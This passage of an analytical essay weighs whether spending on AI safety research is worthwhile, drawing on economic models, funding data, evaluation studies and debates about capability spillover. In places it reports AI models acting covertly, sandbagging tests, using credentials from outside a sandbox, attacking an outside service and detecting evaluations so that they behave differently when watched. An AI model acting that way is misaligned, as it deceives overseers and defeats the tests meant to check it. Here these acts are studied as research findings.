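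Growiec and Prettner estimate how much people would pay to eliminate the risk, but not how much of it alignment research could remove. They give six reasons why alignment is difficult, and add that where research cannot eliminate the risk, the planner in their model may prefer not to develop the AI at all. The model supports a decision not to build the AI at least as well as it supports spending on research.

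### An ordinary cost-benefit test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley price a list of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that the American government could fund over ten years, rather than asking what people would pay to eliminate a risk. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe (one that kills at least 5 billion people) by at least 0.1 percentage points.

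Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of up to 9 billion. If Americans faced the same risk as everyone else, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the range used by the Department of Transportation, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley suppose that the government pays the full cost at once and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounted at 7% a year, that benefit shrinks to $646 billion but still exceeds the cost.

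About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. Many people instead argue for preventing extinction by counting the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think a government could not follow that argument consistently, since it would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on present voters for tiny reductions in risk. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them, and that is already enough to justify much more spending.

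The calculation is careful except for the 0.1-point figure, which rests on a judgement about the whole list of measures. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds consistent with present evidence, and judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They consider this a low bar, and their own best guess is five times higher.

At most $10 billion of the money would go to AI safety and governance. Most of the rest would go to pandemic defences, for which there is better evidence. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics as bad have occurred about once a century. Spending $32 billion a year would be worthwhile if it cut the annual chance of another from 1% to 0.8%. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes to calculate from. With the cautious values above, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself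 if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, but Shulman and Thornley do not estimate the effect of the AI spending separately.

The measures could also pass a government's test without being a donor's best option. If the full list achieved only the 0.1 points, it would cost about $80,000 on average for each life saved, counting lives worldwide. Charities that prevent malaria save a life for roughly $5,000. To prefer the measures to these charities, a donor who ignores future generations would therefore need to think they are much more effective than this, or fund only the best of them.

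### Where the risk estimates come from

Jones takes his baseline of 1% partly from the survey by Grace and colleagues, although the survey's medians were 5% and 10%. Lashkari lists several reasons to distrust such answers: people tend to overstate very small probabilities, give too much weight to vivid possibilities, and change their answers with the wording. Shulman and Thornley also cite surveys, but concede that AI researchers' answers in an earlier one were "implausibly sensitive to minor reframings".

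Others object to the survey itself. Lashkari quotes the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who calls it part of "a well-funded panic campaign" by effective altruists, and Thomas Dietterich, who would have preferred a careful analysis of the risks to a survey about how much to worry. Weiss-Blatt's complaint is a reason to check the methods, but a survey's funding doesn't show that its answers are wrong. Dietterich's objection is harder to answer, because respondents did not have to describe how the catastrophe would happen.

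The survey also doesn't match Jones's model, which requires the chance that everyone will die within about ten years. The respondents gave a chance with no deadline, and they could include outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future. It isn't obvious that losing control should count as the loss of a life valued at $10 million.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) goes further and objects that models like Jones's assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

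The modellers reply that they don't need accurate estimates. Jones chose a baseline well below the survey's median, and he told Gilson that nobody has to believe in a 90% chance of disaster to want to act, and that large measures are worthwhile "even if the probability is 1%". Shulman and Thornley say it is often enough that the risk exceeds some low value. Growiec and Prettner decline to predict the risk and instead ask how much of it would be tolerable.

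That reply works against someone who thinks the risk is 1% rather than 5%, at least if spending is effective enough, but it fails for someone whose estimate is much lower. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of 0.38% from "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. Spread over the rest of the century, that is about 0.05% a decade. Jones's zero condition then gives 0.15, so the best amount to spend would be zero even in his original model.

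A sceptic would have to be quite confident that the superforecasters are right, though. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that they are right and a 10% chance that the true risk this decade is 5%. These models use the average, which is about 0.5%, ten times the superforecasters' figure. Lashkari mentions a more cautious rule for cases where nobody knows the probabilities, which is to choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible ones. Under that rule, weak evidence about the risk would be a reason to spend more.

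### What people pay to avoid extinction

Even if the risk could be estimated reliably, people may not value avoiding extinction as highly as the models assume. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Chevalier (2025) tests this on asteroids, which could also kill everyone. The United States has spent at most about $3 billion on finding and deflecting them. Chevalier guesses that this halved the danger, lowering the chance of an American catastrophe over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. For a population of 340 million, that works out to about $0.75 million per expected life saved. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million. With Chevalier's figure, Jones's zero condition gives 0.3 and the recommended spending is again zero.

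Chevalier nevertheless finds it "incontrovertible" that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk from AI. The asteroid budget shows what governments have been willing to pay, which may be less than people think their safety is worth. In a 2023 poll, only 9% of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and that countries leave the cost to others because everyone benefits from a deflected asteroid. Or people may actually consider extinction less bad than the same number of separate deaths.

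Free-riding could be worse for AI than for asteroids, because a country that neglects AI safety may gain an economic advantage, while no country profits from an asteroid. Spending at the level Jones recommends would probably need an international agreement, even if much of it went to research that one country could start alone.

### How effective would the spending be?

The effectiveness of spending is the least certain input. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and he offers no evidence for that figure beyond testing a wide range of others. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold), a forum post about Jones's paper, says the reduction in risk per dollar is missing, and adds that many people who work on AI risk accuse each other of making it worse. Jones's formula doesn't allow for that possibility,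 because it assumes that more spending always lowers the risk.

The models' assumptions about effectiveness can be compared by asking how far $1 billion would lower the chance of a catastrophe:

| Assumption | Reduction from $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, for the first $1 billion | 1 in 9 million |
| Needed to break even, at $10 million for each American life | 1 in 3.4 million |
| Shulman and Thornley's whole list, on average | 1 in 400,000 |

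Shulman and Thornley assume that spending is more than 20 times as effective as Jones assumes. Part of the difference is reasonable, since they list specific measures against three dangers, while Jones considers budgets so large that the best opportunities would soon run out. But the effectiveness needed to break even lies between the two assumptions, so whether spending is worthwhile depends on which one is used.

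Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the tradeoff for safety research itself. In this scenario, a lab moves computing power from its customers to safety research during 18 months of very rapid progress, and the customers lose services worth about two months' normal use. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. Those benefits are enormous compared with what customers lose, but they depend on assumptions about how quickly research produces useful knowledge and how far that knowledge reduces the danger. Gan describes the results as a scenario built from judgements about risk, not as estimates.

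A $1 billion research programme would need only a 1 in 3.4 million chance of preventing a catastrophe to be worth its cost to Americans now alive. A programme that met this threshold would be worth funding even if the spending shares in Jones's model are far too high.

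## Does money for safety research make AI safer?

Funding safety research makes AI safer only if it pays for research that would not otherwise happen, the research produces a method that works, and a lab uses the method on models that people rely on. There is good evidence that funding produces more researchers, and decent evidence that some of their methods change how models behave in tests. It is much less clear how much those models' behavior also improves outside tests.

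### From money to researchers

In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project had no permanent full-time staff, and its first cohort had five fellows. It grew into MATS, a training programme that now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, as JulianHazell (2026) recounts in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some at the biggest labs and government institutes.

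The $250,000 was only the first grant, not the full cost of the programme. People who get through such a selective process might have found safety jobs without MATS, so the 80% figure can't show how much difference the programme makes. Comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed a place would show this.

The money's effect is easier to see in a case that 80,000 Hours describes. Two researchers leaving a major lab both had other job offers, but a seed grant from Coefficient let them start a new organisation instead. A Coefficient grantmaker thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if the team had been slower or smaller.

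These are success stories that grantmakers chose. JulianHazell, who used to work at Coefficient, adds that many of the most impressive results are too sensitive to describe. Grantmakers also have little hard data of their own. According to 80,000 Hours, they judge AI safety proposals mostly by rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and how similar grants turned out. Still, McAleese's count of technical safety researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025, so the field can add people as its budgets grow.

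### From researchers to methods

According to the *Expert Survey*, Redwood Research developed control research, which prepares for alignment to fail, with funding from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind and staff of Britain's AI Security Institute have since endorsed it. Their endorsements show that they find the idea useful, but not how much risk it removes.

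In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested another method by training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to recall a short set of rules against covert behaviour and reason about them before acting. Covert behaviour included secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers measured how often it occurred in more than 180 simulated situations, chosen to be unlike the training. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

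That is roughly a thirtyfold reduction in both models. Because the team compared each model with its own earlier version, the training almost certainly caused the change. Some covert behaviour remained, and a few of those cases were serious. A 0.4% failure rate is also less reassuring for agents than for chatbots. An agent that faced 1,000 such situations a day would act covertly about four times a day.

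### From methods to released models

Companies also publish test results for the models they sell. In November 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) that it had deliberately weakened. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The rate was 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

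Nearly all of the large fall from 39% to 3.1% had already happened by Opus 5.5. The figures are also weaker evidence about cause than the o3 experiment. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which method caused the fall, or whether donors paid for any of the research behind it.

OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model. In the company's own comparison with rival models, on computer tasks picked to provoke misbehaviour, it caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier model tested, even without the extra protections OpenAI adds to its products. That result did not predict how the next version would perform. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*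 (2026). The Wall Street Journal's account mentioned more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Good alignment in one model evidently doesn't carry over automatically to its successor, so labs have to keep funding alignment work. The lab's decision to shelve a product launch in response to test results is also some of the best evidence that safety research affects what reaches the public, because a test protects people only if a lab acts on the result.

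OpenAI has acted on bad news in other ways too. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On August 7, it restricted where staff could run the Astra model because of early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the restriction slowed OpenAI as a whole far less than it slowed work on Astra.

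### Models that suspect a test

A low rate of misbehaviour is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. In the 2025 study, the models often wrote in their reasoning that someone might be evaluating them. Covert behaviour became rarer when the researchers increased this suspicion and more common when they reduced it. They therefore could not rule out that the fall from 13% to 0.4% came partly from models recognising tests.

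A little algebra shows how misleading this could be. Let *a* be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test:

$$\text{measured rate} = a \times r_{\text{suspects}} + (1-a) \times r_{\text{unsuspecting}}$$

The two *r* terms are the rates of misbehaviour with and without suspicion. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects 30% of tests, the measured rate is about 14%. If a newer version suspects 95% of them, the measured rate is about 2%. The newer version looks seven times safer, but it would behave just as badly as the old one whenever it didn't suspect a test.

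AI models now very often suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, only about 40 of every 1,000 cases would show what the model does when it doesn't raise the possibility. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour in such cases could be as high as 7% (at the usual 95% confidence level). The model might also have suspected a test in some of the 40 without writing it down. Anthropic itself says that the model's frequent suspicion makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI has found that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *AI safety*.

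The gains may still be real. A model could become both better behaved and better at spotting tests, and a model that suspects an artificial situation is often right. Mythos 5.2's sandbox figures may have improved because the model behaves better, because it more often suspects that it is in a sandbox, or both.

Test results can mislead when a model suspects it is being tested. Researchers can reduce this problem by making tests more realistic, reporting results separately for cases with and without signs of suspicion, and looking for those signs in the model's internal workings as well as its writing. They can also study real use, which has fewer cues that suggest a test. But serious incidents in real use are rare, and a lab that waits for one before acting will be too late to prevent it.

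RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, doubts that better tests will be enough. Its founders, some of them cryptographers, point out that testing can find failures but can't show that an important class of failure is absent. They want to define safety properties in advance and build systems with guarantees that people can analyse before release. Such a guarantee would hold whether or not the model detected that it was being tested. But somebody would have to write down exactly what safe behaviour is, which is an old problem in alignment.

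### Can the field use more money?

Research that has helped in the past might still gain little from more money while so few people can vet projects. JulianHazell's rough estimate, which took 20 minutes to produce, is that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants. At the middle of that range, the $1.8 billion that donors expect to give in 2026 comes to about $40 million per grantmaker.

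A shortage of grantmakers holds back spending. While at Coefficient, JulianHazell regularly saw proposals rejected or delayed because nobody had time to evaluate them, even though they were probably good enough to fund. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the extra hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Both men had a reason to encourage job applications, since JulianHazell was writing to promote the career and Muehlhauser's organisation was hiring. But admitting to unspent money and neglected applicants makes a funder look bad, so the shortage is probably real.

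The average return on past grants for safety research can't show how much new donations would help, because it could be excellent even if the marginal return is close to zero.

Some evidence suggests that returns stay high when a funder has enough staff. A Coefficient grantmaker quoted in the newsletter The Counterfactual said that the team had tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled its grants, and that the impact of each dollar seemed about the same. That is better than logarithmic returns, under which tripling the whole field's budget would cut the value of the next dollar to a third. However, this evidence covers only one team, not the whole field, and the team was assessing its own work.

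The Counterfactual nevertheless argues against putting the coming fortunes into research. It says that only a few thousand people work on AI risk, so the field cannot absorb billions, whereas the media and political campaigns can spend such sums immediately.

That seems too strong, and the same essay contains part of the answer. It proposes luring senior researchers away from capability work with packages of $500,000 to $1 million a year. Hiring a thousand of them at the top of that range would cost $1 billion a year. They would also want AI agents. The median researcher at OpenAI now uses $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users run up as much as $23,000 a day. At the median rate, a thousand safety researchers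 would use another $600 million worth over 250 working days.

Safety researchers could therefore spend billions, but doing so well is harder, because a thousand recruits would outnumber the roughly 600 technical researchers, by McAleese's count, who would have to guide them. Higher salaries may also move researchers between safety groups without increasing their total number. Resolution's $160 million grant in July 2026 was a bet that the sceptics were wrong. That one grant exceeded the $140 million that Coefficient's technical safety team, with three investigators, gave in all of 2025.

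### What researchers would fund first

Donors also have to choose between kinds of research. The *Expert Survey*, which rates 105 technical areas, is meant to help them. Its organisers invited 515 researchers, most of whom had published in those areas, and 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who gave their background were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or at non-profits.

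Respondents rated only areas they knew, scoring their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The organisers multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. They left out 29 areas that too few people had rated.

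| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People who rated importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
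| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |

The exact order means little, because only three people rated the top area for importance, and it would have dropped to third if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5. The ratings are more reliable for the fourth area, monitoring agents, which nine people rated, and the sixth, finding hidden or unmeasured abilities, which 16 people rated. After July 2026, both look like good choices.

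Six of the top ten areas were about testing for dangerous abilities, while theoretical work on how neural networks learn came near the bottom. Tests are easier to finish in two years than theories, so the question favoured them. The result is slightly uncomfortable because tests of deception are among the easiest for a model to spoil if it detects signs that it is being tested.

All but one of the 53 respondents considered at least one area both important and tractable. Many of them were in effect rating their own fields, so this result is weaker support for more funding than it may seem.

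The survey is also less useful to large donors because its question is about spending $10 million. Giving that amount to each of the 105 areas would cost $1.05 billion over two years, and donors expect to give more than that for AI safety in 2026 alone, although not all of it for technical research. For bigger budgets, the more useful results are the areas that scored high on importance but low on tractability. Controlling access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Protecting the software supply chain and protecting the stored files that make up a model showed similar gaps. The organisers think such security projects need more than $10 million and two to five years, so research in these areas may be able to use much larger sums.

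### AI systems that do the research

If people are the main shortage, AI agents might relieve it. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's researchers changed what they delegated over those months, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

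Success rates varied greatly by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop". Even so, the median respondent in a survey of 101 people at OpenAI would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents.

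Models do less well on outside tests with stricter standards. Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. In the October round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have sent back work at that level. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models reached the employee standard in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The test is slightly harder than this description suggests, because Epoch had removed a chart-making task once a model could do it acceptably most of the time.

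The models were weakest at generating ideas and identifying the important ones. In the November round, they reused existing ideas and stopped at their first attempts. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

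A team at Princeton gave an AI system two tasks close to safety research: steering a chatbot's personality precisely, and building a fault detector for a type of neural network. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. Researchers who had written two papers on the same questions then graded its work and gave it 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese report of the experiment. The engineering was good. The system ran hundreds of experiments and caught its own fabrications, but it committed to a hypothesis too early, reviewed its own work too leniently, and left much of its time and computing budget unused. Some experts think a better set-up would have fixed part of this.

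These results could date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. When asked about some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's staff credited them to humans, but they said that the company's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

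### Does safety gain as much as capability?

OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher will also do alignment research, but it warns in its September report that "we cannot assume" progress in safety will keep pace. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist publicly called for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules at about the same time.

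Safety could fall behind even if both fields used the same agents. If agents do a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

Suppose the agents work ten times as fast as human researchers. If they can take over 80% of capability research but only 50% of safety research, capability research would go 3.6 times as fast and safety research 1.8 times as fast. Two years would then bring about seven years' worth of capability progress and less than four of safety progress.

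The percentages are invented, but there are reasons to expect a difference in that direction. Capability researchers can often tell from a score whether a change worked. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate on clearly defined tasks, probably in large part because of AI assistance. The Rundown AI notes that such gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals. Much safety research has less clear goals, because an honest model and one that only appears honest can get the same score.

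Checking is therefore the main difficulty. In one of Epoch's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. In a safety experiment, the same mistake could make a model appear to refuse harmful requests. In the November round, models also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes them less reliable as reviewers.

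Automated judges are not much better in other sciences. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science rated AI-generated research ideas, and automated judges agreed with them only weakly. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings came much closer, so models can learn some of this judgment.

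AI agents check work far more reliably when they can run code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another. The agents were dependable when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

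Much safety research suits agents with these strengths. They can build test environments with planted opportunities to cheat, search transcripts for misbehaviour, repeat other people's experiments and attack a model's safeguards thousands of times. They are much less suited to deciding whether a fall in misbehaviour is real. Capability research also includes some work that agents do well and some that they do badly, as the 15% result shows, so the gap between the two fields may be narrower for now than in the invented percentages. The gap would widen if agents learned to invent new training methods before people could trust them to judge alignment.

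### Spend now, or wait for cheaper labour?

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A donor might reasonably keep the money until then and buy far more research with it. Suppose that in two years AI agents will do a piece of work for a tenth of today's price, that half of what they produce survives checking, and that there is a 60% chance the results still come in time to matter. A dollar saved for two years would then buy 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3 times as much useful research, on average, as a dollar spent today. If the price only halves, the saved dollar would buy 0.6 times as much, and spending now is better.

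Whether money spent now makes AI safer also depends on the work it funds. Routine experiments can wait, because AI agents can run many at once and code can check them, but people need to be trained early to judge what the agents produce. Tests that a model can't easily recognise as tests are also worth funding early, because without them nobody will know whether an automated safety researcher is trustworthy enough to use. Some research is needed now because agents are already causing incidents.

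Donors outside the labs who save their money until 2028 also risk being unable to buy the most useful research labour by then. The companies that build the best automated researchers will probably use them internally first, and those companies will decide how much of the researchers' time goes to safety.

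## Can safety research make AI more dangerous?

Funding safety research could do harm. Critics say that it can speed up AI development, that some of the money goes to capability research labeled as safety research, and that preventing small failures now can lead to a much bigger one later. Others worry that visible safety work makes people trust AI systems more than they should.

### Capability spillover

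Capability spillover is a gain in capability that results from safety work. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. To make it helpful, developers ask people to compare pairs of its answers. A second model learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly.

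Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017, because he expected the simplest workable plans for alignment to involve people judging what an AI system does. He wanted a basic version running so that researchers could find its faults and work on better versions. RLHF also suited commercial chatbots. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which reached about 100 million monthly users within two months of its release in November 2022.

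In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends that research. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language-model training at OpenAI together brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He expects safety researchers' accidental contributions to AI progress to be small because they are a small share of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. He also thinks others would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important.

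Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where this post appeared, replied that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capability research, and that RLHF was responsible for most of its success. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft.

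They still disagreed about whether ChatGPT needed RLHF. Christiano thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well, and gave more credit to the free and convenient chat interface. He saw only a modest difference between two earlier OpenAI models, one trained on answers that people had rated highly and the other trained with RLHF. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly. Neither comparison settles the question, because the models may have differed in other ways too.

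If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did less harm but also less good. One critic concluded that the work must have been either neutral or harmful. Christiano answered that most research works by making something happen sooner, and that the harms of an earlier start have to be weighed against the benefits. The benefits depend on what safety researchers did with the extra time. With RLHF, they could study realistic failures, such as models that mislead the people judging them. But Christiano admits that some follow-up work he had hoped for needed models about 100 times larger than he expected, so part of the head start was probably wasted. Even a 16-week acceleration would be a small harm compared with the benefit of several years of useful practice, but a large one if the work could have waited.

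Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose limiting such side effects by requiring safety research to improve safety relative to capability. This applies differential technological development to individual projects. Researchers would measure how much a method improves both a safety score and scores on ordinary tasks. Suppose two methods each raise a model's success at spotting unfamiliar inputs from 80% to 90%, but one also raises its general accuracy by ten points. Only the method that leaves general accuracy unchanged is clearly a gain for safety, because a more capable model avoids more accidents but can also do more damage.

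RLHF looks doubtful by this rule, because people prefer smarter assistants, so training a model on their preferences tends to make it smarter. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather train models on lasting human values and work on honesty instead of general accuracy. Some researchers say they must advance capabilities themselves to study future dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of other people are already advancing capabilities, and safety researchers can use the results.

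The rule is useful for choosing between projects, but it can miss the kind of spillover that worried Habryka. Christiano thinks RLHF mainly made AI systems more useful, without adding much to the abilities that make them dangerous. A method like that could leave capability scores almost unchanged and still attract billions of dollars. It could also increase the total number of failures. If a method cuts failures per task by 30% but makes a product popular enough to double its use, total failures rise by 40%. To apply the rule properly, researchers would have to forecast the commercial effects of their work, which is much harder than running a benchmark.

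Alignment may also make AI more dangerous by making it more obedient. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a would-be dictator gains little from an AI system that ignores orders. They think leaving AI misaligned could also be catastrophic, and recommend more work on robustness, control and especially good governance. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that governments and companies could misuse alignment methods, but opposes stopping the research because autonomous systems would be too dangerous without it.

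### Safety scores that measure capability

A lab could train a larger model, get a higher score on a safety benchmark and advertise this as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how many benchmarks would allow this.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. From these they calculated the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, a technique called principal component analysis. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models, and it gave each model a single capability score. For each safety benchmark, they then compared two rankings of the models:

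$$\text{capability correlation} = \text{rank correlation}(\text{capability score}, \text{safety score})$$

A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation below 40% as low.

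| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people like | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups of people alike | 33.2% |
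| Calibration error | Being as confident as its accuracy justifies | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. More capable models knew more about ethics but behaved less ethically in games. The last result is almost true by definition, since that benchmark scores a model lower for knowing more.

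A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with models' general ability. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models. It can still show which of two training methods works better on the same model, because the model's underlying ability is held fixed. Ren and colleagues accept this but report that researchers have abandoned such precautions before. A high correlation may also mean that a real safety problem is shrinking as models improve, so researchers could work on jailbreaks or sycophancy instead. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety well.

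Ren and colleagues suggest several reasons why people mislabel capability gains as safety. Companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants, and people tend to assume that anything a safety team publishes is about safety. Ren and colleagues do not measure how common each reason is. The incentive to describe a project as safety research has presumably grown since 2024, because donors now have far more money to give.

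Later models are consistent with two of the negative correlations. GPT-4o was highly capable and flattered its users, and OpenAI treats even the cheapest GPT-5.6 model as having High capability in biological and chemical risk. These are only examples, and the other correlations may have changed, since the study's models are more than two years old.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a grant fund that would pay only for projects whose correlation with capability was below a threshold. The threshold could be higher if very powerful AI was far off, or if projects brought a lot of safety for each unit of capability spillover. The proposal is theoretical and includes no new measurements of how well benchmarks separate safety from capability. It would also be hard to apply to fields such as interpretability, which Ren and colleagues left out because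 those fields had no well-established benchmarks.

### Bigger failures later

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) make a more radical argument against safety research. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb high enough for the fall to kill her, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

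They apply the same reasoning to AI:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues use "failure" to mean something like an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues find this conclusion implausible themselves, but challenge anyone who rejects it to say which premise is wrong.

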